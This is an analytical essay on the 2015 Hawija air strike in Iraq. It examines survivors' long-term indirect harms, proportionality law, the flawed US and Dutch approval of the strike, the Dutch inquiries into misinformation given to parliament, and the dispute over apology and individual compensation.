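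The Pulitzer Center reported the case of Omar, who was four at the time of the strike. He was running past his parents' car that night when its petrol caught fire and burned his face. The hospital admitted him because his burns were so severe, but its doctors lacked the means to treat them. ISIS refused the family permission to leave, so his parents paid a smuggler to get them out. Doctors in Kirkuk told them it was too late, because he had needed immediate treatment to avoid permanent scarring. By the age of 11, he had stopped going to school because other children bullied him.

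Yusra Khalaf was 12 when shrapnel hit her arm. The hospital turned her away, and her mother sewed up the wound at home. At 20 she could hardly move the arm and was still at school, while her younger sister had graduated.

Both cases support most of Gould's chain, but they weaken its first link. A working substation would not have got Yusra admitted to the hospital, because ISIS often refused patients who had not sworn allegiance to it. Many doctors had already fled, and electricity had been scarce since at least January 2015. The Pulitzer Center describes the town as cut off from power before the strike. The explosion added to these problems by damaging the hospital and a health centre and stalling the water supply. But the team had no comparison group, such as a similar town under ISIS that escaped an explosion of this kind, so it is impossible to say how much of the failed treatment was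 due to the bombing and how much to ISIS.

Gould and her co-authors argue that ISIS's rule over Hawija, which the coalition knew about, amplified the effects of the strike. This is useful for anyone planning an attack to know, because a wound is more likely to become a disability when people cannot reach a doctor or leave town.

Many people did flee Hawija, so the claim that they could not needs qualification. PAX cites data from the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, that show more than 46,000 people displaced from Hawija in June 2015. PAX links this displacement to the strike because the dates largely coincide, but this is only suggestive, since people were also fleeing ISIS. Escape was dangerous and expensive, and ISIS executed men it caught trying, so the families with the worst injuries and the least money were probably the most likely to be unable to leave.

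The explosion destroyed 20 car dealerships, five ice factories and three brick factories, and PAX estimates that at least 1,900 people lost their livelihoods. Families sold jewellery and other possessions to pay for operations. Where a parent had died or could no longer work, children left school to earn money. An employee of the agricultural department told the researchers that farm production had fallen by 30 per cent and that the local research centre now grew 200,000 saplings a year, down from 1.2 million. These last figures are the hardest to attribute to the 2015 explosion, because the district spent another two years under ISIS.

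In an interview published by PAX (2021), the mayor said the main station was still not operating. By January 2025, the electricity department could distribute more power than before the strike, after the UN Development Programme had helped provide a mobile substation. This came far too late for Omar and Yusra. In 2024, PAX found at least 125 people with medical problems who had been 12 or younger on the night of the explosion.

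### War as "undoing"

Four years after the report, the same four authors returned to this material in *Investigating Remote Warfare as the Radical Undoing of Life* (Gould, Demmers and colleagues, 2026), an article in the geography journal *Antipode*. They ask what the interviews imply about what war is. The article starts from the people under the strikes and argues that harm "reverberates and compounds" long after the aircraft have left, whereas military accounts tend to treat war as a series of strikes, each with a time, a target and a result. In this view, remote warfare is essentially the undoing of bodies and homes, and also of people's ability "to seek redress and speak back".

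That last element is the main addition to *After the Strike*, because it treats the loss of a remedy as part of the harm rather than as a separate, later political failure. Hawija offers considerable support for this. A family without a death certificate has trouble proving a death. For more than four years, survivors had no official confirmation of which country had bombed them, so they did not know which government to petition. The article also connects to Gould's earlier work on strategic ignorance, because a ministry that says it cannot know who died leaves survivors to prove who did.

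"Undoing" is too strong a word for what happened next. The survivors PAX met knew exactly which country had carried out the strike. Some asked how long the victims of Srebrenica had waited for compensation, so they could estimate their own wait. Others said they did not trust the Dutch government but did trust the Dutch courts, and a group of them went on to sue. The strike and the silence after it made it much harder for these people to speak back, but they still did. The word fits better for those who died unidentified or whose families have scattered, and the interviews could not reach them.

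### Resentment in Hawija and Mosul

*After the Strike* also warns the states that did the bombing that the lack of an apology and of real reconstruction feeds anti-Western feeling and could create a breeding ground for the next terrorist organisation. The first claim has direct support. One man asked Boer, who worked on the research for PAX, "Are we less human than you are?" When PAX and Ashor held focus groups with 28 survivors in 2025, they again found frustration and resentment towards the Netherlands. The second claim is a prediction, and the interviews offer little evidence for it. Survivors who put their hopes in a Dutch judge are angry, but they are not obviously likely to join an armed group.

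*Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy* (Krick, Petkun and Revkin, 2025), a much larger study from Mosul, north-west of Hawija, allows a partial test. It used a 2018 survey of 1,458 residents, conducted about eight months after Iraqi forces and the coalition had driven ISIS out of the city. An elite Iraqi unit first fought from house to house in East Mosul, with little air support and under orders to limit civilian casualties. It took such heavy losses that the less disciplined Federal Police led the fighting in West Mosul, where commanders could call in air strikes more easily and troops relied heavily on artillery. Respondents in the west were eight percentage points more likely than those in the east to report that someone in their household had died in the battle.

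They were also substantially more likely to say that Iraqi forces were at least somewhat likely to kill innocent civilians, which the researchers used as a measure of whether people saw those forces as legitimate. The difference remained when the researchers compared people who had themselves suffered similar harm. Krick and colleagues conclude that civilians judge an army by how and why it causes harm, not only by whether it harmed them.

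This study has the comparison group that the Hawija research lacks, and it suggests that careless force can make an army lose standing even among people it did not hurt. But several things changed between east and west Mosul. The Federal Police were mostly Shia and the city mostly Sunni, so one can't attribute the whole difference to bombs and shells. The survey question is also an imperfect measure, because someone in West Mosul who thought the troops likely to kill civilians may have been describing what had happened there. The study covers conduct during a battle and attitudes to Iraqi forces. It does not test whether years of neglect by a distant state make things worse, or whether resentment leads to violence.

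### How much indirect harm a commander must consider

A strike can cause people to lose their health and their work years later. Under the rule of proportionality, the law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Kanetake, whose interest in Hawija comes partly from Gould's programme, asks how much, if any, of the long-term, reverberating harm those who order a strike have to take into account.

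One argument for including indirect harm comes from the wording of the rule. The legal scholars Robinson and Nohle point out that "concrete and direct" describes only the military advantage, not the harm. In 2017 a study group of the International Law Association similarly said that commanders must consider all indirect harm that a reasonably well-informed person could foresee, however long it takes to appear, but not harm that nobody could have foreseen.

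The US Department of Defense counts a much narrower range of harms. The December 2016 edition of its law of war manual includes only "immediate or direct harms" that are foreseeable, partly because more remote ones are so difficult to predict. A commander must count the deaths of hospital patients if destroying a power plant connected to the hospital would soon kill them, but may leave out the job losses caused by destroying a tank factory. Kanetake agrees with another scholar, Cotter, that it is hard to find a consistent principle behind the manual's examples.

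Under the American approach, only some of the harms in Gould's chain would count in Hawija. Patients who died soon afterwards because the hospital had lost power could count, at least if planners should have expected this, but a man still out of work eight years later because of an untreated injury probably would not. He might count under the study group's approach if a well-informed planner could have foreseen that harm.

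Kanetake argues that what counts as foreseeable changes over time. The International Committee of the Red Cross ties foreseeability to lessons from past attacks, so each careful study of a bombed town adds to what a commander can reasonably be expected to know. Research on urban services has already found patterns in how damage spreads from one service to another, and that the effects are worse in places already weakened by conflict. By this reasoning, *After the Strike* has some legal weight for future operations, despite its limits as a survey. The same reasoning gives governments an incentive not to investigate, because the less anyone records about indirect harm, the easier it is to call the next case unforeseeable. The standard of a "reasonably well informed person" offers some protection against this, because a commander cannot meet it by ignoring published research.

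Kanetake does not say whether the strike on Hawija was lawful. Even a full account of the indirect harm would not settle the question, since a court would still have to weigh that harm against the value of destroying a factory that supplied ISIS with car bombs. The court would also first have to consider whether the harm was foreseeable. The secondary explosion destroyed the substation, so a planner could have foreseen the loss of power only by foreseeing a blast of that size.

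## What Dutch inquiries and policy show about accountability

Gould argues that fighting from a distance weakens the control that parliaments, voters and courts have over war. Hawija is a good case for testing this, because the American and Dutch governments have since released many of their records and several committees have reviewed them.

### A five-day approval

United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) describes how the strike was approved. A working group accepted the factory as a possible target on 28 May 2015. The coalition's commander approved it the next day for an expedited strike, and the bombs fell on the night of 2 June. The commander expected the loss of the factory to "moderately degrade" ISIS's ability to make car bombs for its offensives in the Tigris valley. The CIA agreed that the site probably belonged to ISIS,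 but warned of possible collateral damage because it was next to a residential neighbourhood.

The collateral damage estimate gave little sign of this danger. According to The Intercept (2022), it listed a shed as the only other structure the bombs were likely to affect. The estimate covered only the effects of the coalition's own weapons. American rules left out secondary explosions because nobody could consistently measure or predict them, and commanders only had to keep the extra risk in mind. This omission matters little for many targets, but secondary explosions were the main danger at a bomb factory.

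The strike hit its target accurately, but it also destroyed 25 buildings in a residential area that began roughly 500 feet to the north. The explosion reached 400 feet (about 120 metres) from the target, and a visible shock wave travelled beyond 750 feet.

The investigating officer concluded that the strike was lawful and that planners had no reason to expect civilian casualties. The officer argued, among other things, that thirteen other recent attacks on ISIS bomb factories had caused no comparable damage. But thirteen cases are too few to rule out a rare disaster. Even if all the sites were alike, thirteen strikes without one are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as about one in five per strike. Some of the thirteen also took place after Hawija, so the planners could not have relied on them. The officer recommended assuming in future that attacks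 on such sites would cause some secondary explosion. Airwars reports that the coalition then began to require closer study of this risk in densely populated areas.

### The Dutch veto

The Dutch had their own check on strikes, an officer known as the red card holder who could refuse one on behalf of the Netherlands. Ministry documents that journalists obtained in 2020 show that military chiefs went ahead with the Hawija bombing despite being told that its impact could exceed the official estimate. According to DutchNews' *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020), they judged the expected effect "not excessive given the expected military advantage".

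Airwars reports that the red card holder also knew the estimate might be too low, but had not received the CIA's warning. A senior officer from another country told Airwars that at least one coalition member had refused the strike. This is one unnamed source, but if the account is right, a national veto could have stopped Dutch aircraft from carrying out the attack.

In 2020 the government set up an independent committee under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager to find out why civilians had died. It reported in January 2025. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, a central finding was that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, could not verify what the Americans told them, and had no Dutch military lawyer on hand to advise the red card holder. The committee also found, according to PAX, that the Netherlands could and should have known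 that the area was populated and that many displaced people lived there. It concluded that the Netherlands had taken a major risk, because it also knew too little about the amount of explosives in the factory.

Some of these failures had causes other than distance. The Dutch could have assigned a lawyer to the red card holder however far away the target was. In a debate in May 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de commissie-Sorgdrager naar de Nederlandse wapeninzet* (2025), one member said that planners had ignored public UN reports about the local population, which anyone in The Hague could have read. The dependence on American intelligence fits Gould's argument better, since a state with nobody on the ground has fewer ways to check a target for itself. Yet the CIA's warning already existed, and it did not reach the Dutch officer because of how the allies shared information.

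### What the ministry knew and what parliament heard

The Sorgdrager committee established that on 9 June 2015 the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, received Centcom's finding and, with the ministry's top officials, saw a video of the attack and its aftermath the next morning. In a February 2026 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence cites the committee's conclusion that the viewers must have realised it was extremely unlikely that no civilians had died. The committee thought the minister should have told parliament in confidence. The government's denial to parliament came two weeks after the viewing.

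Hennis also told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. According to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the committee found that the pilot had no say in the matter, so the safeguard she described did not exist.

These findings support Gould and Stel's account of official denial and secrecy, but they less clearly show intent. One member said in the May 2025 debate that the committee had found that the government deliberately misinformed parliament. A motion tabled that day, *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025), described the information as repeatedly incorrect, incomplete and late, which could also result from carelessness.

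One dispute shows how officials could know about possible civilian deaths without having a written record of them. The committee criticised the commander of the Dutch detachment for leaving suspected civilian casualties out of his after-action report. He had telephoned the ministry within hours to say that civilians might have died. A separate panel of three outsiders later cleared him. It found that Dutch commanders recorded in these forms only what they or a coalition partner had observed, and that just one of more than 500 forms mentioned suspected civilian casualties.

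So the ministry had the warning, but its standard report left it out, which could have happened without anyone lying. This supports the broad idea of strategic ignorance, but not the charge that officials pretended not to know.

The handling of the missing footage also points to poor procedure. The ministry told the Sorgdrager committee that a Dutch F-16's recording from the morning after the strike had been overwritten, but it was in military archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel throughout the inquiry. Staff found it while looking for material for the victims' lawsuit, and the minister told parliament in March 2025, two months after the committee had reported. A second committee, under Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had withheld the footage on purpose. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confused terminology.

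The original recording had been available in The Hague since February 2024, when the Sorgdrager committee was still at work. Parliament cannot do its job if it receives false information, whether because of deceit or a badly kept archive. In a January 2026 addendum, the committee concluded that the ministry's conduct had impeded parliamentary control to an unacceptable degree.

Legal oversight was also slow. According to Airwars, the public prosecutor did not open an investigation until nine months after the strike, and it took 15 months before investigators interviewed the pilots.

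### Talks with the ministry

From 2020 to 2024 Gould led a group that negotiated with the ministry about civilian harm. The group included PAX, Airwars, Amnesty International and the Center for Civilians in Conflict. It wanted the ministry to be more open about its strikes and to do more to prevent, investigate and respond to harm, including indirect harm. After about a year it presented ten recommendations, according to Utrecht University's *After 'Hawija'*.

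These organisations needed public pressure as well as expertise to get a hearing. In 2016 Airwars ranked the Netherlands last among 13 coalition members for openness about air strikes, and ministers dismissed the criticism. Airwars first met the ministry's policy staff in July 2019, but broke off cooperation later that year, when the ministry would neither confirm nor deny its role in the Hawija strike. The formal talks came only after the press had exposed the strike and parliament had held a series of angry debates. This pressure gave the ministry a reason to want an outside partner, and Airwars' data made it a useful one. Defence officials have said that attitudes were already changing, but they agree that the scandal sped up the change.

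In 2022 the ministry announced a five-step plan. It has since opened a public reporting point for suspected civilian harm and published its procedure for handling reports. It also checks before, during and after each mission whether it can release more information. A 2020 agreement requires it to tell parliament within a week of opening an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties. After the Sorgdrager report, the ministry promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike and to tell parliament at the start of a mission what intelligence it has, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

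It is hard to say how much of this the talks achieved, because the one-week rule dates from the year they began and the promises about intelligence were a response to the Sorgdrager report. Apart from reviewing footage taken just after a strike, the ministry still does not search for evidence of civilian harm on its own initiative. Airwars says it is unclear how officials will assess the reports they receive. The ministry expects to finish revising its rules on mission archives in 2027 and to make the existing archives searchable by 2028.

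Gould studied the ministry while also negotiating to change it. This gave her a close view of how officials think but also a stake in the outcome, so her judgement of the talks should not be the main evidence that they worked. In 2020 she, Demmers and Snetselaar described Airwars' cooperation with the Pentagon as co-option, yet in the same year their own programme held talks with the Dutch ministry. PAX, a member of the group, has kept criticising the ministry over compensation, which suggests that cooperation need not silence critics.

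### The Mosul investigation

In March 2026 the ministry acknowledged that a Dutch air strike on a University of Mosul building in March 2016 had killed seven civilians: two men, four women and a child. It apologised and offered their relatives compensation. According to Just Security, the ministry opened an investigation in 2023, after reports by Dutch journalists, and its investigators visited the site and interviewed witnesses.

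They found that the intelligence for the strike was seven weeks old. It described the building as temporary housing for ISIS members and their families. By the time of the attack, those people appeared to have left, and two other families were moving out to escape bombing nearby. Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, so this was another strike that killed civilians even though people followed the procedure.

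Airwars had reported the case to the US military in 2017. Centcom rejected it for lack of information and did not pass it on to the Dutch, who first learned of the allegation from the press in 2023. Centcom still classes the allegation as "non-credible", despite the evidence the Dutch have published.

This investigation is strong evidence against the claim that such facts can no longer be established. ISIS controlled Mosul when the bombs fell, just as it controlled Hawija, and the investigation began seven years later. Hawija would certainly be harder to investigate, because the dead were spread over a whole district, while the seven people killed in Mosul were in one building. An investigation might never produce a complete list of the dead, but it could confirm many individual deaths. In December 2019 parliament passed a motion asking the government to make every effort to investigate the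 victims in Hawija further, with the help of NGOs, the UN and local authorities.

The ministry was less generous about injuries. Two people were burned in Mosul while trying to rescue relatives from the building. The ministry refused to respond to these claims because it could not independently verify them and did not regard the burns as a direct result of the strike. This reading is narrow, given the government's repeated promises to consider indirect harm.

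### Apology and community projects

The Dutch government apologised for the consequences of the Hawija strike in 2025. On 15 January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in Hawija before about 100 residents. Survivors had asked for an apology in person, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence reports that the visit meant something to the community. The ministry still holds that the strike was lawful. In *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News quoted a rather different apology, for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". Translation may explain some of the difference, but the distinction between an error and a lawful act with terrible results became central to the argument over money.

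In 2020 the government had chosen to fund projects for the whole town instead of paying individuals. Two UN agencies carried them out between 2021 and 2023 for more than 4.5 million dollars. They repaired 200 shops, ran a temporary work programme for 400 people and improved the electricity supply. PAX and Ashor found that nobody had consulted the survivors. Local officials and representatives estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of those who benefited were victims of the strike. The survivors in their focus groups did not know that the Netherlands was paying, or why, until Dutch journalists visited in 2023.

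The estimate of 5 to 15 per cent is rough because it comes from two interviews. But the work programme was likely to miss many victims, since it was also open to people who were not victims and many victims had left the town. The Sorgdrager committee called the compensation "too little, too late". In May 2025 the government promised about 10 million euros for further projects, but in June 2026 it was still working out how to spend the money. The government had also said in June 2024 that it would look into medical help for people injured as children, but PAX later complained that it had heard nothing more from the government.

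### The refusal to pay individuals

Ministers had long argued that identifying the victims and their losses would be too difficult. In April 2026 the Dutch outlets Investico, BOOS and De Groene Amsterdammer reported that much of the evidence existed but that the Ministry of Defence had not used it. PAX's *Ministry of Defence ignores files on victims of the Hawija bombing* lists death certificates, medical records and property documents. Ashor keeps a database of more than 300 victims and had offered it to the Dutch several times. A government office in Kirkuk that compensates war victims under Iraqi law also held applications from many of them. According to PAX, Dutch officials never contacted the office.

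Brekelmans's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused individual compensation in a parliamentary debate on 25 June 2026, recorded as the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*. She said the strike was lawful, so the Netherlands was responsible for its consequences but not legally liable. She argued that paying individuals would create an expectation of payment after every future lawful strike and would be hard to do fairly after ten years. She also said parliament itself had demanded that no money reach ISIS sympathisers.

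Her critics replied that voluntary payments exist for cases in which a state does not accept liability, and that the Netherlands had made such payments in Afghanistan. Kati Piri, an opposition member, raised the case of a five-year-old who, according to a death certificate signed by a judge, had died in an explosion on 3 June 2015. She pointed out that only one bombing had taken place that night. Another member noted that the Kirkuk office already screens applicants for links to ISIS.

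These replies largely answer the practical objections, at least for well-documented deaths. Lost business income would be much harder to establish, as Piri accepted. The argument about precedent is more serious, because a government that pays once will find it awkward to refuse the next family. But the ministry's policy is to decide each case separately, and it has already agreed to pay in Mosul. Yeşilgöz explained that decision by saying that the Mosul strike, with present knowledge, was not lawful. This rule is consistent, but it makes a bereaved family's compensation depend on whether the attack was lawful, not on what the family lost.

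Yeşilgöz also said that the newly reported evidence would have made no difference, because practicality had never been the only reason for refusing. The record partly supports her, since the government had cited both practical problems and precedent from the start. But Sarah Dobbe of the Socialist Party said parliament had accepted community projects because ministers told it that nobody could trace the victims. This is close to what Gould and Stel mean by useful ignorance. As long as individual payments seemed impossible, ministers had less need to defend their unwillingness to make them. That unwillingness has become harder to defend. Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that even two governing parties, D66 and CDA, were open to individual payments.

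The lawyer Liesbeth Zegveld filed a claim with the ministry on behalf of 47 Iraqis in April 2020, and NL Times reported in February 2022 that Iraqis were suing the Dutch state. The case was still undecided at the time of the June 2026 debate. Yeşilgöz told parliament that the government would pay if the court ordered it to. In a separate case, a Dutch court ruled in November 2022 that the Netherlands had wrongfully bombed a residential complex in Afghanistan fifteen years earlier.
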